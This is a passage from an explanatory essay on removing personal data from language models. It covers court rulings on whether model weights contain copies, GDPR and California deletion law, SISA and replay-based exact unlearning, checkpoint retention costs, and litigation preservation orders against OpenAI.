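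The settlement did not affect the existing Grok models. The same month, the Irish authority requested the EDPB's 2024 opinion on AI models. In April 2025, the Irish authority opened a formal inquiry into whether X had lawfully used public posts to train Grok. If it finds the training unlawful, it could consider a proportionate order covering the models as well as the posts.

Individuals have also tried to have information removed from language models. The Austrian privacy organisation noyb complained in 2024 that ChatGPT gave a public figure the wrong date of birth. According to noyb, OpenAI offered to block answers about him but claimed it couldn't correct the date. In 2025 noyb filed a complaint in Norway for a man whom ChatGPT had falsely described as the murderer of his children. It asked the Norwegian data protection authority to order OpenAI to delete the defamatory output and adjust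 the model to stop such errors.

These complaints show a limit of deleting training data. The false murder story presumably didn't come from a document that OpenAI could find and remove. The model combined some correct details about the man's life with an invented crime, and retraining it without his data might make it invent something else. ChatGPT stopped repeating the story after OpenAI connected it to web search, but noyb argued that the false information might still be in the model. The man urgently needed the output corrected, whether or not the false information remained in the weights.

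### Whether weights contain copies

Within one week in November 2025, courts in London and Munich reached different results in copyright cases about whether a model contains the works it was trained on. These rulings don't settle whether a model contains personal data, because copyright protects creative expression and Marta's phone number isn't creative, but the factual question is similar.

On 11 November, the Munich Regional Court held that OpenAI's models reproduced song lyrics in their weights as well as in their answers. The case was brought by GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters and had obtained largely accurate lyrics of nine well-known songs by entering simple prompts into ChatGPT. The court found that the lyrics were too long and complex for the matches to be a coincidence. It held that the weights reproduced the lyrics even though they stored them only as probabilities,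 because a user could make them perceptible again with a simple prompt.

OpenAI had argued that its models learn general patterns and do not store individual texts, much as Hamburg's data protection commissioner had argued about names. The court also rejected the defence that EU law permits copying for text and data mining. That exception allows copies made to analyse works, but the court considered a lasting copy in the finished model to fall outside it.

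On this reasoning, every stored version of the model that can reproduce the lyrics contains a copy of them, including an internal checkpoint. The court largely granted GEMA's requests for an injunction, information and damages, but did not order OpenAI to destroy a model. An injunction could still force OpenAI to change the weights, because a filter would block the answers but leave the copy in the model. OpenAI said it disagreed with the judgment, which was open to appeal.

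On 4 November, the High Court in London ruled largely in favour of Stability AI, which makes the image generator Stable Diffusion. The photo agency Getty Images dropped its claim about the training itself because it had no evidence that the training took place in the United Kingdom. It argued instead that the model was an "infringing copy" that Stability had brought into the country. The judge accepted that an intangible object such as a set of weights could be an infringing copy. She held that Stable Diffusion's weights were not one, because they did not store Getty's photographs and never had, even though training on the photographs had changed them.

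In the terms used for Marta's post, the London court held that weights are not a copy of a work merely because the work influenced them, while the Munich court held that they are a copy if the work can be recovered from them. The two rulings are easier to reconcile than their outcomes suggest, because the Munich court had evidence of recovered lyrics, whereas the London court proceeded on the basis that Stable Diffusion stored none of the photographs. A model like Llama 3.1 70B, from which Cooper and colleagues recovered nearly all of a *Harry Potter* novel, would be a much harder case under the English approach. Getty received permission in December 2025 to appeal on the meaning of "infringing copy", so the London court's reading may not last.

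As Kaminski notes, American copyright law expressly allows courts to order the destruction of articles "by means of which" someone may reproduce unlawful copies. A model that reproduces text from books arguably fits that description. The largest settlement so far did not require the destruction of any models.

In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, authors sued Anthropic over books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. Judge William Alsup held in June 2025 that training on books was fair use, but that building a permanent library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic then agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 480,000 books. It also agreed that, once the settlement became final, it would destroy the pirated files and the copies it had made from them, except any it was legally required to preserve. According to Reuters, a judge was still considering the agreement in spring 2026.

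The settlement requires Anthropic to destroy files but not models. This follows from the ruling, in which the judge found the training lawful but objected to how Anthropic acquired and kept the books. A tokenised cache made from the pirated files should count as a copy to destroy. Weights trained on those files would count only if "copy" had the meaning the Munich court gave it, and the parties did not agree to that definition.

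### California's definition of personal information

The California Consumer Privacy Act lets residents ask businesses to delete their personal information. AB 1008, in force since 1 January 2025, amended the Act's definition of personal information to say that it can exist in various formats, including paper, ordinary digital files and "abstract digital formats". The law's examples of abstract digital formats are compressed or encrypted files, metadata and "artificial intelligence systems that are capable of outputting personal information".

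Under this definition, the test is whether the system can output the information, so a company can't answer a request by pointing out that its weights contain no readable text. This statutory test is close to the EDPB's but simpler, because it doesn't depend on how likely someone is to extract the information or how much effort that would take.

The definition fits some artifacts better than others. The checkpoint from batch 91,000 can output Marta's number when loaded into ordinary software for running models, so the company would have trouble arguing that the checkpoint is exempt because it hasn't been released. An optimizer state can't output anything by itself. It might still qualify as another abstract format, since the definition's list of formats only gives examples, but someone would first have to show that it contains personal information.

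AB 1008 changed what counts as personal information but did not widen the right to delete it. That right covers information a business collected from the person making the request, and the law generally excludes information that person lawfully made public. If Marta lived in California, a developer that scraped her advertisement from an open forum could rely on both limits to refuse her deletion request, even if its model output her number.

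The instrument marketplace would have a weaker position. Marta sent it her number in a private message, and it trained its adapter on that message. If the business is large enough for the law to apply and the chatbot can output her number, her deletion request would presumptively cover both the stored message and the adapter, subject to the law's exceptions. The marketplace could retrain the adapter without her message in a few hours.

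## Records that must be kept in order to delete

The instrument marketplace can retrain its adapter in a few hours because it still has the base model and the other 19,999 messages. Removing Marta's post from the base model is harder. To do it without starting again, the developer needs a clean checkpoint with its optimizer state, a record of what the run did afterwards, and the rest of the training data. These files contain other people's data, so the developer needs a reason to keep them too. If it deletes them all as a precaution, it must retrain from the beginning or settle for suppressing her number, which may leave the number recoverable.

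### Training in separate pieces

Bourtoule and colleagues designed a training method around future deletions in *Machine Unlearning*, a 2019 paper that shares its title with the later survey. They call the method SISA, for sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated. With ten shards of ten slices each, it works like this:

1. The developer divides the data at random into ten shards and trains a separate model on each. The models exchange nothing during training.
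2. Within each shard, the developer adds the data one slice at a time and saves the weights before each addition.
3. To answer a question, the developer runs all ten models and combines their answers, for example by majority vote.

If Marta's post is in the seventh slice of one shard, the developer reloads the weights it saved before adding that slice and retrains that shard's model without her post. The reply quoting her number is probably in another shard, so a second model must be retrained the same way, but the other eight never trained on her number.

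The savings shrink quickly as requests accumulate. Deleting twenty randomly placed records affects about nine of the ten shards on average. *Efficient Knowledge Deletion from Trained Models through Layer-wise Partial Machine Unlearning* (2024) lists the burden of simultaneous requests across shards among SISA's limitations. The method also suits large language models poorly because each of the ten models learns from only a tenth of the data, and the developer would have to run all ten for every answer and store about a hundred sets of weights. Some later designs isolate only the data used to adapt an existing model, which would suit the marketplace better than the base model's developer.

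SISA's guarantee assumes that the published model doesn't influence who asks for deletion, as Gupta, Jung and colleagues note in *Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (2021). Chourasia and Shah give an example in which this assumption fails. Suppose a simple "model" is the published sum of three people's numbers. If the sum is negative, everyone with a negative number asks for deletion, and if it is positive, everyone with a positive number does.

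If three people's numbers are −2, −1 and 2, the sum is −1, the two people with negative numbers leave, and the new sum is 2. If the numbers are instead −2, 1 and 2, the sum is 1, the two people with positive numbers leave, and the new sum is −2. Someone who knows how people react and sees only the new sum can tell whether the deleted records included −1 or 1, even though the developer recalculated the sum correctly. This would hardly matter for one post in a web-scale corpus, but it might for a small dataset about people who know each other.

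### Recording a run so that it can be repeated

*Unlearning at Scale* describes a system that keeps ordinary training with a single model but records it precisely enough to repeat it. For each microbatch, the small group of examples that the processor handles at once, the system in X's paper writes a 32-byte log entry:

| Field | Bytes | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Tag computed from the example identifiers | 8 | Checks that the entry matches the list of identifiers |
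| Random seed | 8 | Reproduces random choices |
| Learning rate | 4 | Sets the size of the update |
| Step number | 4 | Shows which weight update the examples belong to |
| Number of examples | 2 | Checks the size of the microbatch |
| Flags | 2 | Mark where a weight update happens |
| Checksum | 4 | Detects a corrupted entry |

A separate manifest lists the identifiers of all examples in order. To delete some of them, the developer:

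1. finds the earliest update to which any of them contributed and loads the latest checkpoint saved before it;
2. creates a new copy of the tokenised data without the deleted examples;
3. repeats the run from the log, replacing each deleted example with a dummy text whose weight in the calculation is zero.

The dummies keep every other example in its original place. The system also sums the examples' losses instead of averaging them, because removing one of four examples from an average would change the divisor from four to three and make each of the other three count for a third more. When all the examples behind an update have been deleted, the system skips the update, because Adam would otherwise move the weights using its averages of earlier gradients.

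X tested the system on three models:

| Model | Examples deleted | Original run | Replay | Log and manifest | Starting checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | Random 5% | 370 s | 311 s | 1.3 MB | 649 MB |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 400 of 4,000 | 1,723 s | 1,715 s | 1.0 MB | 4.9 GB |
| Pythia 2.8B | Random 5% | 3,183 s | 3,136 s | 4.1 MB | 11.1 GB |

In all three tests, every weight and the whole optimizer state matched, bit for bit, those of a separate run that used the same dummies. For Pythia 2.8B, 2,775,208,960 weights were identical. The two runs shared most of their code, so the comparison wouldn't reveal a bug that affected both in the same way. The match does show that the replay works after the developer has removed the deleted text from the data the replay reads.

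The replays took almost as long as the original runs because they all had to start from the beginning. The smallest model's replay was faster, but so was a replay that deleted nothing, which took 320 seconds. The method is therefore exact and provides a record of the procedure, but it doesn't guarantee a saving in compute.

These conditions were also much easier than those of a large pre-training run. X started from existing models and recorded only some additional training, so the replays could not have removed the effect of any original pre-training data. Each test processed one deletion request on one GPU. Using one GPU makes exact repetition simpler because rounding depends on the order of additions, which can vary when several GPUs combine their results. In 64-bit arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. BLOOM's training combined results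 from 384 GPUs, and X has not shown that the system can reproduce a run across even two.

A developer can remove Marta's influence by restarting from a clean checkpoint and leaving out both texts that contain her number. Rounding may make the new weights slightly different each time, but they still come from a run that never used those texts. Removal therefore doesn't require bit-for-bit equality, which is mainly useful as evidence. Thudi and colleagues showed that an inspector can't confirm a deletion from the weights alone, but an inspector with the log could repeat part of an exactly reproducible run and check that the result matches. The developer could still cheat by replacing both the files and the codes used to check them, so someone outside the company should hold a copy of those codes from the start.

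The system can't help with models whose developers didn't keep such records. X acknowledges that even with the records, a replay can't show whether the data remains in backups, caches, the original pages or older checkpoints.

### How much of the run has to be repeated

Suppose a run uses each example once, and *m* examples at random positions must be deleted. With an ideal checkpoint just before the earliest of them, the average share of the run to repeat is about

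*m* / (*m* + 1)

This is because *m* + 1 random points on a circle divide it into *m* + 1 arcs, and by symmetry each arc averages 1/(*m* + 1) of the circle. Cutting the circle at one of the points and straightening it gives a line with *m* random points. The stretch before the earliest point therefore averages 1/(*m* + 1) of the line. The developer can keep that part of the run and has to repeat the rest.

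Real checkpoints are rarely in the ideal place. The table compares the ideal placement with sets of five and fifty evenly spaced checkpoints. Each set includes the starting state as its first checkpoint.

| Deleted examples | Ideal checkpoint | Fifty checkpoints | Five checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 51% | 60% |
| 2 | 67% | 68% | 76% |
| 20 | 95.2% | 96.2% | 99.8% |
| 203 | 99.5% | 99.97% | Almost 100% |

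Keeping fifty checkpoints instead of five saves 9% of a run for a single deletion and less than 4% for twenty deletions. For the model with 7 billion weights, fifty checkpoints take up 4.9 TB instead of 0.49 TB, and there are ten times as many files that may contain somebody's data. A developer that expects many requests therefore has little reason to keep more than a few checkpoints for replay.

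Marta's case is worse than these averages. The reply quoting her number was in batch 200 of 100,000, so the developer would have to repeat at least 99.8% of the run.

Handling deletion requests together saves a lot of compute. Twenty separate deletions would take as much compute as about ten full runs, while one replay that removes all twenty examples takes less than one full run. But the GDPR requires erasure without undue delay, which Chourasia and Shah take to mean typically a month, so a developer can't collect requests for a year before acting on them. The developer could delete the copies in its datasets immediately and replay the run at regular intervals, but it would still have to justify the delay in removing the data's influence from the weights.

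Training last on the data that people are most likely to ask to delete can also shorten the replay. In one of X's tests on Pythia 160M, the deleted examples all came late in the run, and the replay covered only 41% of it. *Hubble*, however, recommends putting sensitive data early, so that later training can make the model forget it. This protects everyone, including people who don't know that the developer has their data, whereas a shorter replay helps only when someone requests deletion. For a public model trained on scraped pages, early placement seems better, since few of the people in the data will ever make a request.

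### Leaks from stored partial results

Some unlearning methods store partial results, which can leak deleted data over a series of releases because the usual unlearning guarantee covers only one published model at a time. Chourasia and Shah proved that, however strict the guarantee is, some method can satisfy it for every release and still reveal a deleted record to someone who sees enough later releases, even if they never saw a version from before the deletion.

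Suppose, for example, that a secret file still records whether a deleted patient had a certain illness, and each new version of the model contains a yes-or-no answer that matches the file 52% of the time. An attacker learns almost nothing from one version, but the majority answer from 1,000 versions is correct about nine times in ten, and the majority answer from 10,000 is almost always correct.

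The proof shows that such a method can exist. It doesn't show that every stored partial result leaks, and few companies release thousands of versions. A clean checkpoint can't cause this leak because it contains no trace of the deleted record. The leak can come from anything the developer computed from the record and still uses, such as SISA weights saved after training on the affected slice. A developer that uses SISA should therefore replace those weights when it retrains the shard, even if it never publishes them.

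Chourasia and Shah's alternative adds noise during further training. It carries over only the model, which already meets the guarantee. For simple models, the number of steps needed to remove the data doesn't depend on how many records the developer deletes at once. For more complex models, the guarantee requires further assumptions, and the noise is likely to make a large language model worse.

### Storing less data to begin with

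Deleting data conflicts with keeping records partly because of how researchers define exact unlearning. The usual definition compares the unlearned model with one retrained on all the remaining data, which generally requires having all that data available. Lu and colleagues cite a 2025 proof that exact unlearning under this definition requires storing the entire dataset even for linear classifiers, which sort examples into two groups by adding up weighted features.

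Under the system-aware definition, only what the system still stores matters. Suppose an e-mail provider has 100,000 messages, picks 1,000 at random to train a spam filter, and discards the rest. If the sender of a discarded message asks for deletion, the provider doesn't have to do anything. If the request concerns one of the 1,000, the provider retrains the filter on the other 999.

This would fail the usual definition, because retraining on all the remaining data would mean drawing a new sample of 1,000 from 99,999 messages. But the provider can't draw from messages it no longer has, and neither can someone who breaks into its systems. Lu and colleagues' definition therefore seems more sensible for a provider that really has discarded the other 99,000 messages, but it would be misleading if the provider still had them in a backup.

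Instead of choosing examples at random, their algorithms keep those that affect where the classifier draws the line between the two groups. They work for classification but not for language models, which improve with more text and train on nearly everything their developers collect. A language model's developer should filter out personal data before training and discard anything not needed for the finished model or a planned replay.

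### A court order to keep deleted chats

A lawsuit may also require a developer to keep data. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in late 2023 for using its articles to train their models, and other news publishers later brought similar cases. The publishers wanted ChatGPT's output logs, which contain users' conversations, as evidence that the chatbot reproduces their work. OpenAI normally removes a chat from its systems within 30 days after the user deletes it.

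In January 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang refused to order OpenAI to preserve all its logs. She asked whether it could separate or anonymise the chats that users wanted deleted. OpenAI didn't say in its later answers whether it would do so without an order, and on 13 May she issued one in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation* (2025). OpenAI had to preserve and segregate all output logs that it would otherwise delete from then on, whether at a user's request or because of privacy laws. According to a summary by the law firm Duane Morris, *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights*, the court thought it was too early to consider whether the order was proportionate.

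In *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), OpenAI said the order covered the Free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT and most business use of its API. It did not cover ChatGPT Enterprise or Edu, or business customers whose contracts prevented OpenAI from storing their data. OpenAI called the order an overreach, but stored the chats in a separate system that only a small, audited legal and security team could access.

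OpenAI's duty to preserve new chats ended on 26 September 2025, under an agreement the court approved in its *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025). OpenAI still had to keep the data it had already segregated, except for logs of requests from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It also agreed to keep preserving logs from accounts linked to about 90 websites the publishers had named, wherever the users were.

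The European exception depends on where the user was, which may not be where the person discussed in the chat lives. Suppose a customer in Ohio pasted Marta's advertisement into ChatGPT in June 2025 and deleted the chat the next day. Marta's number would stay in the segregated store even if she lived in Germany. If a customer in Germany had done the same, the agreement would no longer have required OpenAI to keep the number.

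The court has since ordered OpenAI to produce logs that it had kept anyway. On 5 January 2026, District Judge Sidney Stein upheld orders requiring OpenAI to give the publishers a sample of 20 million de-identified chats from the tens of billions it retains in the ordinary course of business (Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026)). MLex's *OpenAI must produce 20m anonymized ChatGPT conversations to news outlets* (2026) reports that he found Wang had "adequately balanced" users' privacy against the chats' relevance. In March, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs that predate its filter against reproducing protected texts, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

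OpenAI may also be penalised for deleting data. In July 2026 the publishers asked the court to punish it for hiding and destroying evidence (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026, *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI*). *NYT Motion for Sanctions v. OpenAI July 9 2026* (News Plaintiffs, 2026) asks the judge, among other things, to tell the jury that OpenAI deleted billions of logs. OpenAI replied in August that the publishers had mischaracterised events and were complaining about routine practices in a large lawsuit (Mealey's, 2026, *OpenAI Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs' Discovery Sanctions Motion*). As of 2 November, the publishers were still waiting for a ruling on the main copyright questions (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*).

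These orders concern chat logs, but a court could order a developer to preserve checkpoints or training data for similar reasons. A publisher might need the checkpoint from batch 91,000 to show that a model had memorised its articles before the developer trained the model not to recite them. A company that already deletes old checkpoints on a regular schedule is in a stronger position than one that starts deleting them after a lawsuit begins. Even so, it may have to suspend that schedule during the lawsuit.

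### What European law allows or requires a developer to keep

The GDPR's exception for legal claims, in Article 17(3), would let a developer in a lawsuit keep a checkpoint that contains Marta's number if the checkpoint is necessary as evidence. Because the exception covers only what is necessary, it would not let the developer keep fifty checkpoints if two would answer the question in dispute, or train a new model from a checkpoint it kept. Once the claim is over, the exception no longer applies.

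The exception for legal obligations covers only obligations under EU or member state law. An American preservation order doesn't qualify by itself, so a company that had to keep Europeans' data under one would need to rely on the exception for legal claims. It's uncertain whether that exception would apply, which makes the geographical exception in OpenAI's agreement a sensible compromise.

The EU's AI Act obstructs deletion less than its long retention periods suggest. Article 18 requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those used to select job applicants, to keep technical documentation for ten years after the system goes on the market. Article 19 requires them to keep the logs a system generates automatically during use for at least six months, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. The EU postponed these duties, among others, in July 2026.

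The Act requires providers of general-purpose models to keep their technical documentation up to date, but doesn't say how long they must retain it. A provider based outside the EU must appoint a representative there, who must keep a copy for ten years after the model goes on the market. Signatories to the Code of Practice promise to keep earlier versions of their documentation for ten years.

Documentation mostly describes the data and the training, so these retention periods don't justify keeping the corpus, the optimizer states or every checkpoint. Test logs are an exception, because the documentation for a high-risk system has to include them. If a test log contains Marta's number, the developer could replace the number with a note that the model completed a real phone number correctly. The log would still document the result without storing her personal data for ten years.

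### Restricted access and keyed identifiers

Restricting access makes leaks less likely, but storing personal data is still processing under the GDPR, so the developer needs a lawful reason for every restricted file it keeps. It also can't promise that the files will stay restricted, since a court may later order it to hand them over. Restricted access is appropriate for evidence in a lawsuit or for the few clean checkpoints that a developer would use in a replay. It doesn't justify keeping a checkpoint with Marta's number just because someone might find a use for it.

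The manifest is easier to deal with. X warns that keeping identifiers may conflict with a deletion policy if they reveal who someone is, and suggests keyed pseudonyms. If the developer holds the key to those pseudonyms, random record numbers with a separate lookup table are safer. After deleting Marta's post and its row in the table, the developer only has to keep a list of the numbered positions in the run that are now blank, so that the next replay leaves them blank too. Once any backups of the table have expired, that list reveals nothing about Marta.

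Random numbers also make the records small enough to keep for a long time. For Marta's run, with 100,000 batches of 1,024 examples processed eight at a time, the log entries would take up 410 MB. An eight-byte identifier for each example would add about 820 MB. Together they are just over 1% the size of one full checkpoint.

Neither measure removes other people's data from the corpus and the checkpoints, both of which a replay needs. The corpus for this run would contain about 210 billion tokens, or 420 GB. A checkpoint that is free of Marta's data may still contain data from the next person who requests deletion. In that case, the developer has to replay from an earlier checkpoint and replace the later ones with new checkpoints from that replay.

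The developer can defend keeping these files only if it uses them to delete data. If it tells Marta that replaying the run would be disproportionately expensive, it can't also tell a regulator that it needs an archive of old checkpoints to replay runs for people like her.
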